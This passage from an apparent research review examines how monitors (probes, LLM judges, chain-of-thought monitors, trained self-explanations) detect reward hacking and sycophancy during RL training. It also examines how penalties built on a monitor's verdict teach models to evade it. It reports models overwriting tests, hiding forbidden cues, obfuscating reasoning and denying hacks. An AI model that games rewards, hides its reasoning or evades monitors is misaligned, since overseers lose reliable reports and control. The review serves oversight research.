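In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to solve a math problem with a prompt that contained the solution and an instruction not to look at it. In the other, it had to choose a pronoun for a sentence without relying on stereotypes about professions. Grading models gave correct answers high scores, but lowered them if the model admitted in its explanation that it had used the forbidden solution. The best strategy was therefore to use the solution without admitting it.

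Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses was enough to show the effect. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

The researchers then used DPO to train the model on the grader's preferences. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the suggested answer only when the cue was present. With the larger of two graders, the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task rose from 14.1% to 25.0% when they took a majority vote over 16 responses. With the smaller grader it fell to 9.8%, so the damage depends on which explanations a particular grader scores low. On the mathematics task, the share rose from about 27% to 34% with both graders.

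The researchers tried to remedy this by giving the grader the missing information. Before the grader scored each response, they reran the prompt without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the solution or relied on a stereotype. On the pronoun task with the larger grader, unfaithful explanations fell from 25.0% to between 7.5% and 11.7%, depending on the exact rule for adding the sentence. The remedy barely helped on the mathematics task.

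This danger applies to any trained self-explanation that a grader can see. Ferreira and colleagues point out that later preference training could undo the honesty that verbalization fine-tuning taught. A developer who wants to keep using self-reports as evidence should hide them from every grader that scores the task, or at least from those that can't check them against behavior.

### The comparison that is missing

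No published study appears to have used a trained self-explanation, an activation probe and a chain-of-thought monitor in the same reinforcement learning run, so there is no direct evidence that any one of them would reveal behavioral drift sooner or more reliably than the others.

Several studies come close to testing this. Jiang and colleagues trained a coding model with either an ordinary probe or the hybrid of asking and reading from earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. But the hybrid supplies a fixed "Yes," so the model never reports anything, and they used both signals as penalties. Wong and colleagues likewise used probes and language-model judges to intervene in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a suitable schedule. It applies chain-of-thought monitors to 16 evenly spaced steps in each of six controlled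 runs and uses them to identify when hacking began.

Yan and Hewitt's judging task would suit the missing comparison because the model's reasoning reveals so little there. At each checkpoint, researchers could ask the model how its scores would change if the two company names were swapped, then swap them and check its answer. They could also train a probe beforehand on examples of biased judging, have one monitor read the reasoning, and have another read only the visible exchange. They could measure how often each method raises a false alarm on the copy trained with the true reward.

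The other monitors would also need to be tested on a second run without explanation training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* found that training an observer made the assistant easier to read with every other method. If explanation training has the same effect, testing all the methods only on the run with explanation training would make the probe and the chain-of-thought monitor look better than they would be without it.

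## What happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward?

When a monitor flags a cheating rollout, the developer will usually want to act on the flag. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the rollout's reward. But because the penalty depends on the flag, a model can avoid the penalty by evading the monitor while still cheating.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

If each flag costs λ and a share m of the rollouts misbehave, then

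average reward = average task reward − λ · [m · recall + (1 − m) · false positive rate].

Training can shrink the penalty by lowering m, as the developer intends, or by lowering the monitor's recall, which is monitor evasion. Recall depends on how the model writes and on its activations, and training changes both. Lowering recall can even yield more reward than lowering m, since the model keeps the reward from misbehaving.

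The coding environment that Wong and colleagues built shows how accurate a monitor has to be. A hack earns the full 3.5 points, 3.0 of them for passing the tests. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time by the stage at which hacking breaks out, so it earns about 1.55. With a penalty of 3.0 per flag, honest work pays better only if

recall − false positive rate > 1 − honest success rate = 0.65.

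On responses that included hacks from runs without any penalty, the researchers' main judge had 67% recall and a 3.5% false positive rate, a gap of 0.64 between the two rates. Their standard probe had 51% recall and a 9.6% false positive rate, a gap of 0.41. By this calculation, which extends one the researchers made for a monitor with 90% accuracy, hacking had a higher expected reward than not hacking under either monitor, even before any evasion began.

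### Penalties that most runs survived

Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They counted a coding run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if accuracy fell below half its starting level. Most of the runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still counted as hacking. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did far worse than models trained in an environment without the loophole.

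To find out how much of this was due to evasion, the researchers simulated monitors that can't be evaded. They flipped a random share of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy has a gap of only 0.40 between recall and false positive rate, so based on its starting figures, the judge should have given much better protection. It didn't, which suggests that it lost much of its accuracy during training. Direct measurements support this, showing that its accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs, so holding a second judge in reserve would have helped only a little.

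All the judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it. Models trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B, the main judge. A developer choosing a judge to use in the reward therefore learns little from its score on a fixed set of examples.

Probes failed in two stages. At first, the model used kinds of hacks that the probe would have misjudged even on the original model's activations. Once hacking was common, the activations changed too, and the probe scored the same text lower than it would have on the original model. Wong and colleagues call this drop *representation drift*, and it averaged 0.24 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. Probes on distant layers showed no such drop, so they might still be useful for monitoring a run in which another probe sets the penalty.

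A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment suppressed hacking much better, both in repeats of those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, its scores still drifted down by 0.32.

Tracking behavior through the alarm rate can be misleading. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none by the end. The hack rate was negligible throughout, so the flags were all false and their decline didn't reflect a change in hacking.

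### How much the monitor should count

Wong and colleagues measure how far a monitor dominates the reward by averaging, over the first 20 training steps,

dominance = |monitor penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|).

The format reward here is the 0.5 points for code that compiles. If a typical batch earned 1.1 points per response from the task and lost 0.3 to penalties, dominance would be roughly 0.27. The researchers varied dominance by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the monitor's score.

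Higher dominance was associated with less hacking (r = −0.65) and, much more weakly, with more representation drift in probes (r = −0.24). Small or rare penalties had no effect, because hacking still increased the reward even when the monitor caught some of it. The researchers also tried doubling the penalty and making it proportional to the probe's score. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers that the probe scored as harmless.

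A gentler option is to drop flagged rollouts from the update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for a flagged hack. This still favors evasion to some extent, because a hack that the monitor misses keeps its full reward. With probes, dropping rollouts eliminated representation drift, although some runs still hacked in ways the probe had never been able to detect. With judges, dropping rollouts worked no better than penalizing them.

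Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every true hack from the training data, four of ten runs ended in hacking. They counted a response as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in the data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests. Dropping the hacks removed one source of encouragement but did not discourage them directly, as a penalty would have.

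Fel and colleagues found a similar contrast with Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file the model had been told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Dropping the rollouts that peeked prevented this in only one of three runs. Subtracting a score based on the model's activations from the reward nearly eliminated peeking in all of them, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

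### A better result for sycophancy

In Wong and colleagues' medical environment, each patient's question suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model receives a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. Qwen3-4B became more sycophantic during training even though accurate answers received more reward. A simple judge penalty reduced this somewhat, but a simple probe penalty did not.

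The researchers then used what they had learned from the coding runs to adjust the training. They lowered the threshold for a flag, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, switched to a more capable judge, and, with the probe, dropped flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them. Compared with unmonitored training, sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge. In both cases, it fell to the level of models trained without the flawed reward. The share of correct answers fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

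Easier questions help because honest attempts earn reward more often. In the coding environment, an honest success rate of 50% would reduce the required gap between the monitor's recall and false positive rate from 0.65 to 0.50. Even without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easier set of programming problems ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hard set.

The lower threshold made the probe look terrible by ordinary standards:

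| Threshold for the sycophancy probe | Recall | False positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Lenient | 75% | 48% | 27 points |

At the lenient setting, the probe discards nearly half of the good responses. If the training program only drops rollouts, this mostly wastes data. The larger gap would also help a developer who only wanted to watch for drift, because a given rise in sycophancy would change the alarm rate more than three times as much.

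The same changes were less reliable for biographies, where the flawed reward gave double weight to the amount of detail and the model responded by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their interventions fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

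### Penalizing the score or training through it

A probe's verdict can enter training in two ways. In *reward shaping*, the training program lowers a finished rollout's reward according to the probe's score. With a *direct loss penalty*, the program calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the probe's score, then adjusts the weights to reduce that score. This penalty can lower the score for a text without making the model less likely to write it.

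Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two methods in the coding environment where they had already tested their monitor on an ordinary training run. They kept the monitors fixed and trained GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, twice as long as before, with three runs per method. In the reward-shaping runs, each flagged token incurred a 4-point penalty, and a response with many high-scoring tokens lost its 4-point reward for passing the tests. Afterwards, they fed the 553 responses from their earlier test through the trained models to see whether the monitors still detected the hacks.

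| Method and monitor | Hacking during training | Alarms on known hacks at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, new monitor | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Reward shaping, linear probe | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all |
| Direct penalty, new monitor | Returned in all three runs | None |
| Direct penalty, variant of the new monitor | Returned in one of three runs | None |
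| Direct penalty, linear probe | Returned in all three runs | None |
| Direct penalty, difference in means | Returned in all three runs | None |

The monitors' lack of alarms in the lower four rows was unrelated to how the models behaved. The variant monitor flagged no known hacks in any of its three runs, although two had little hacking and the third had a lot, so a developer who relied on it could not have told the good runs from the bad one.

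After direct penalties, the new monitor still ranked hacking tokens above others with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993, so the information was not necessarily lost. Instead, the monitor's scores had mostly dropped below the old threshold. A developer with a set of known hacks could perhaps restore the alarms by choosing a new threshold, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this during training. They also measured AUROC on old responses, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would recognize new hacks written by the trained models.

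Fel and colleagues report the same pattern on the puzzle task. With a direct penalty, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. With reward shaping, its accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly fitted probe reached at least 0.97 in every case, but fitting one requires labeled examples of the behavior. In a longer experiment on harmful requests, a direct penalty eventually drove the original probe's AUROC to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

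These results make reward shaping look much safer than it did in the runs by Wong and colleagues, where an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce representation drift. One likely reason is that their standard probe learned from general examples of deception, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their monitor on synthetic examples of the exploits the environment allowed. A monitor that catches nearly every early hack leaves few successful hacks for training to reinforce. This is an inference, since the models and tasks also differed. It can't be the full explanation, because Fel and colleagues also succeeded with a direction taken from hacks on unrelated programming tasks.

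A reliable probe doesn't guarantee good behavior either. In the experiment on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues also computed the score on a frozen copy of the original model. The original probe stayed fairly accurate, but with extended training the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which got low harmfulness scores but were useless.

### Penalties on reasoning

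Chain-of-thought monitors have done worse when their verdicts were used as penalties. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught nearly all of a model's cheating when its verdicts did not affect the reward. They also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. The model kept cheating, but the monitor no longer detected most of it. This result is the main experimental basis for the advice not to train against the chain of thought.

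*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026), which Wong and colleagues cite, found that penalties can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the monitor sees only the output. Drori and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, a model that learns to produce innocent-looking output may also start to produce innocent-looking reasoning. And because the output depends on the reasoning, training reinforces innocent-looking reasoning if it tends to lead to output that escapes the penalty.

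Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose an extra reward to counteract this pressure. It favors reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt, the training program samples 16 responses and calculates

information = log p(output | its own reasoning) − log [average of p(output | reasoning) over all 16].

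If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the 16, the result is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reasoning is boilerplate that would fit any output, the two probabilities are equal and the result is 0. The program adjusts the result for the length of the output, caps it, and adds it to the task reward.

In one of Anwar and colleagues' environments, Qwen 7B had to solve hard mathematics problems, but the grader also accepted any negative number. When the reward combined the grader's score with a chain-of-thought monitor's verdict, the model learned to submit negative numbers after reasoning that looked genuine. The extra reward is small when a negative number has nothing to do with the reasoning before it. The researchers report that adding this extra reward prevented such concealment in several environments. They also report that it maintained monitorability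 about as well as rewarding the model whenever the monitor reached the correct verdict, a method that requires true labels.

The method has a gap in its logic, which the researchers acknowledge. Reasoning can be informative about the output in general without being informative about whether the output is a hack:

information about the output = information about the hack + everything else.

The reward depends on the total, so it can rise even if only the second part increases. In the extreme case, the model could copy its answer into its reasoning, though this did not happen in the experiments. The approach also requires reasoning to reward, so it can't help with habits a model picks up without planning.

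### What a penalty could do to self-explanations

None of these experiments penalized a model for what it said in a trained self-explanation, so we can only infer the consequences. There is reason to expect them to be worse than with an outside judge. A judge has its own weights, so a model can change the judge's verdict only by changing what it writes for the judge. But the model writes the self-explanation, so training can change that verdict directly. In this respect, penalizing a self-explanation is more like a direct loss penalty than a penalty from a judge.

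Suppose a model defers to users on 30% of a fixed set of questions and admits it 80% of the time when asked. Ignoring false admissions, it reports deference on 24% of the questions. If a developer penalizes each admission and the figure drops to zero, the model may have stopped deferring or may have learned to deny it. The reports would be identical in both cases, and only running the questions with and without the users' opinions would distinguish them.

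Learning to answer "no" is also likely to be easier than giving up sycophancy, because it changes only one short answer. Giving up sycophancy means changing thousands of different responses and losing whatever reward they earned. Chain-of-thought monitoring is partly protected from this problem on hard tasks, because a model that needs to write out its reasoning can't stop doing so. Self-explanations lack this protection, because a model doesn't need to answer a question about itself to complete any task.

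The strength of the effect would depend on how training is set up. If the explanation is part of the rollout, the update directly lowers the probability of the admission. If the developer asks for the explanation separately and penalizes only the original response, the update doesn't directly target the admission, but it still changes the weights that produce both. Continued explanation training would counteract the effect as long as its labels still matched the model's behavior, but nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

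*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, because doing so could teach the assistant to evade the observer. The researchers did not test this, but they found that training the observer changed the assistant, and argue that this makes it plausible that training the assistant would change the observer. They also leave open whether rewarding the observer for accuracy would be enough to keep it reliable if the assistant became misaligned.

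A separate reward for honesty at least removes the most obvious incentive to lie. Suppose an accurate report adds H to the model's reward and admitting a hack subtracts λ. If a false denial adds nothing and always escapes the penalty, the model does better by admitting the hack only when H is greater than λ. A developer who raises the penalty to discourage hacking would then have to raise the honesty reward as well, or the model would do better by lying. With no penalty for admission, any positive H is enough. This is the case for keeping the honesty reward separate, as the confession scheme and observer training both do.

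Even when answers and reports are rewarded separately, both rewards update the same weights. The spillover that Drori and colleagues found from outputs to reasoning could therefore, in principle, also occur from answers to reports. For example, if graders mark down answers that admit a mistake, the model might also become less willing to admit mistakes in its confessions, even though the answer graders never see them.

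Developers can also recreate the penalty without intending to. If they drop every rollout in which the model confesses to a hack, training would still reinforce the hacks it doesn't confess to, just as dropping flagged rollouts favors hacks that a monitor misses. Choosing the checkpoint with the cleanest self-reports would partly select for models that don't report their hacks, though far more weakly than thousands of training updates with the penalty would. Repairing the environment is safer. If the model reports that it passed by overwriting the tests, the developer can protect the tests so that the hack no longer earns reward, whether or not the model admits to it in the next rollout.

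## What each signal costs, compared with testing the behavior directly

Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the reward removes the model's direct incentive to evade the monitor. The monitor still requires labels and computing time, and it sometimes causes unwanted changes to the model. A simpler alternative to asking the model about its own behavior is to remove the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes.

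### Setup, checks and side effects

The table assumes that no verdict affects the reward.

| Signal | Setup | Cost per check | Side effects on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained self-explanation | Two runs of the starting model per label, then hours of training | One short answer | Shifts ordinary behavior, even with a penalty |
| Observer | About 50,000 labeled examples, then reinforcement learning | One answer token, or about 1,700 tokens with reasoning | Shifts the assistant's behavior and makes it easier to monitor |
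| Introspection adapter | Hundreds of fine-tuned copies | One written answer per question, usually with many questions | None on the run, since it works on a copy |
| Probe | A set of labeled examples | Almost nothing | None |
| Chain-of-thought or transcript monitor | Written instructions | A second model reads the text and may write thousands of tokens | None |
| Direct test | A named cue and often a judge | Two full responses | None |

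For the refusal task, Guo and colleagues had to generate and judge nearly 47,000 full responses to label 23,436 training prompts. No training run used more than two Nvidia H200 chips, and most finished within eight hours. A developer could skip the labeling by using labels from a similar model, though using Llama's labels to train Qwen lowered the accuracy of Qwen's explanations from 88% to 69%.

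An introspection adapter needs far more preparation. Shenoy and colleagues list 682 fine-tuned copies in eight categories of behavior, and the six categories used for their main adapter contain 598 of them. One adapter works for every later variant, so this preparation makes most sense for a developer who plans many runs from one starting point.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes that a probe reuses work the model has already done. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that checking every exchange with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of running the system. Probes can still be expensive to train. Training one on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training one on short inputs.

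The Gemini researchers also combined the two methods, letting their probe decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made the fewest errors when the probe sent 8% of cases to the language model, and it could beat the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

Large outside monitors are at the other extreme. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, GLM-5.3 averaged 6,077 tokens per judgment on the lying test. At that length, judging the roughly 100,000 responses in one of Wong and colleagues' small runs would take about 600 million tokens.

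### What the penalty holds back

Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit drift during explanation training. The penalty applies to every change in the answers it covers, including changes the developer wants.

Suppose the original model gives answer B 20% of the time and answer A otherwise, and reinforcement learning pays 1 for B and 0 for A. Without a penalty, training would push B toward 100%. With one, training maximizes

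q − λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p),

where q is the new probability of B. The maximum satisfies

q(1 − q) = λ(q − 0.2).

B stops at 45% when λ = 1, the weight in Guo and colleagues' main experiments. It reaches 92% at λ = 0.1 and exceeds 99% at λ = 0.005. Coupling appeared at about λ = 0.005 in their supervised runs, so a weak penalty may be enough. Nobody has tested a weak penalty against a reward, and the right weight would depend on the size of the reward.

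The penalty could also distort the monitoring. If it covers the prompts the developer asks the model about, it may reduce sycophancy on those prompts while sycophancy grows on others. The model would then report, correctly, that its answers to those prompts had barely changed. The developer should therefore ask about prompts the penalty doesn't cover.

### Why not just remove the cue?

A developer must already suspect that a user's opinion swayed an answer before thinking to ask the model about it. The developer could instead delete the opinion, run the model again and compare the answers. This measures the behavior itself, so it doesn't matter whether the model understands itself or reports honestly. Karvonen and colleagues concede this about their own task, writing that "one could just run the counterfactual instead of asking the model."

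Price is one possible reply. Suppose that true sycophancy rises from 20% to 30% between two checkpoints, and that the developer has 1,000 test items for each. Suppose also that the model's reports are wrong 12% of the time, whether or not it was sycophantic. Then

reported rate = 0.12 + 0.76 × true rate,

so the reported rate rises from 27.2% to 34.8%. The rise has shrunk from 10 points to 7.6. Treating the two sets of items as independent samples, chance moves the direct comparison by about 1.9 points and the reported one by about 2.1. The direct rise is therefore 5.2 times its standard error, and the reported rise is 3.7 times. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample, self-reports need (5.2 / 3.7)², or about twice, as many items for the same confidence.

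Each item needs one short answer instead of two full responses, but the model still has to read the prompt. The table is based on a 300-token prompt, a 30-token question and a 500-token response. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues paid for Claude Opus, writing a token cost five times as much as reading one. Costs are in units of one token read, exclude any judge, and assume the same error rate for every report.

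| Method | Cost per item | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test, full responses | 5,600 | 1,000 | 5.6 million |
| Self-report, one token | 335 | 2,000 | 0.67 million |
| Self-report after 1,700 tokens of reasoning | 8,830 | 2,000 | 17.7 million |
| Direct test, one-letter answers | 610 | 1,000 | 0.61 million |

Short self-reports cost about an eighth as much as direct tests with full responses. This advantage disappears if the model reasons at length before reporting, or if the questions are multiple-choice, as in the hint task, where the direct test needs only two letters. Self-reports therefore save the most when responses are long, but researchers have tested them least in that setting.

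The saving also depends on the error rate. With borrowed labels, 31% of reports are wrong, so asking would require nine times as many items as direct testing instead of twice as many. Karvonen and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B, which often answered "yes" when asked about hints that hadn't swayed it, would require about 14 times as many. At that point, asking saves little compared with testing full responses.

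### When the error rate drifts too

If the error rate stays at 12%, the developer can recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.12) / 0.76.

But a self-report's error rate can drift like any other monitor's. Suppose sycophancy stays at 20% while the share of wrong reports grows from 12% to 25%. The reported rate rises to about 35%, and the formula, if it still assumes 12% of reports are wrong, puts sycophancy at about 30% instead of 20%.

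The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose sycophancy does rise to 30%, but the model now admits only 63% of real cases instead of 88%. The reported rate stays at 27%, so the developer sees no change. Asking more questions would not help in either example, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the reported rate, which differs from the real one.

### Finding the cue by experiment

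Direct testing also has a limitation, because somebody has to think of the cue to test. The AI agent that Karvonen and colleagues used to investigate odd responses can come up with cues itself. It reads 30 responses to each prompt, proposes causes for any unexpected behavior common among them, and tests each cause by editing the prompt and sampling another 30 responses.

In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses and explained in its chain of thought that the show was popular. When the agent moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses. The experiment showed that the show's position affected the choice, which the chain of thought had not mentioned.

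A run on 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300 in Opus fees, or $1.90 per investigation, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The much larger dataset for training Qwen to predict the effects of edits cost about $26,000, as much as eight such runs. A developer with only a few checkpoints to examine would therefore spend less by investigating each one. Another investigator, Qwen3.5-397B, also produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.

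Tools that read activations did not reduce the need for experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from Google's Gemma model and a proposed edit, then asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Opus scored an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three such tools, including activation oracles. Another of the tools describes activations in ordinary language, but its descriptions included the causal link in only three of the 479 cases where the edit did change the behavior.

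The models also couldn't reliably name the cue themselves. After Qwen3-8B was trained to explain its behavior in its own words, without a suggested cause, it named the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected its verdict on a story, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. On other behaviors, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled the strongest ones, because the explanations were confident but often wrong about those effects.

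Some causes of a model's behavior can't be removed from a prompt. If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, without this showing in its output, there may be no single phrase responsible. Self-reports would be most valuable in such cases, but developers would have no experiment to check them against. Karvonen and colleagues use checkable questions as a proxy, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones. Success gives some reason for confidence, but how much depends on how similar the two kinds of question are.

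### Cheap questions with spot checks

For causes that a developer can remove, it makes sense to ask often and test a few items directly each time. With the figures above, 2,000 short questions and 100 direct tests per checkpoint would use 1.23 million units, about 22% of what 1,000 direct tests would use. The same 1.23 million units would cover 220 direct tests without any questions. The rise from 20% to 30% would be 2.4 times its standard error with those 220 tests, compared with 5.2 times with the 2,000 questions.

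The developer uses the 100 tests to check the reports. If the error rate rose from 12% to 25%, the expected number of wrong reports would rise from 12 to 25, while chance moves the count by only 3 or 4. In the example where the model admits fewer cases, the number would rise to about 20, which is suspicious at one checkpoint and would be convincing if it recurred at the next. When either the reported rate or the number of errors changes this much, the developer can run all 1,000 direct tests.

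The developer should choose the 100 items at random, including many where the model's self-report was "no." The Gemini system forwards only the cases where its probe is uncertain. Applying that rule to self-reports would miss a model that had learned to confidently deny sycophancy.

Asking the model questions can also narrow down a long list of possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviors to two older Claude models and asked what might have caused them. For each behavior, the established cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A developer could have a language model list dozens of candidate cues, ask the monitored model about all of them, and directly test those whose reported influence has grown. The developer would also need to test a random few of the others, in case the model had failed to report an increase.

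This mix is good at detecting a change but much less efficient at measuring its size. To estimate the true rate without assuming a fixed error rate, the developer can use the tested items to correct the reports:

estimate = reported rate on all items + (true rate − reported rate) on the tested items.

Matching the precision of 1,000 direct tests at a 30% sycophancy rate would then take about 680 direct tests and 2,500 questions, and would save only 17% of the cost.
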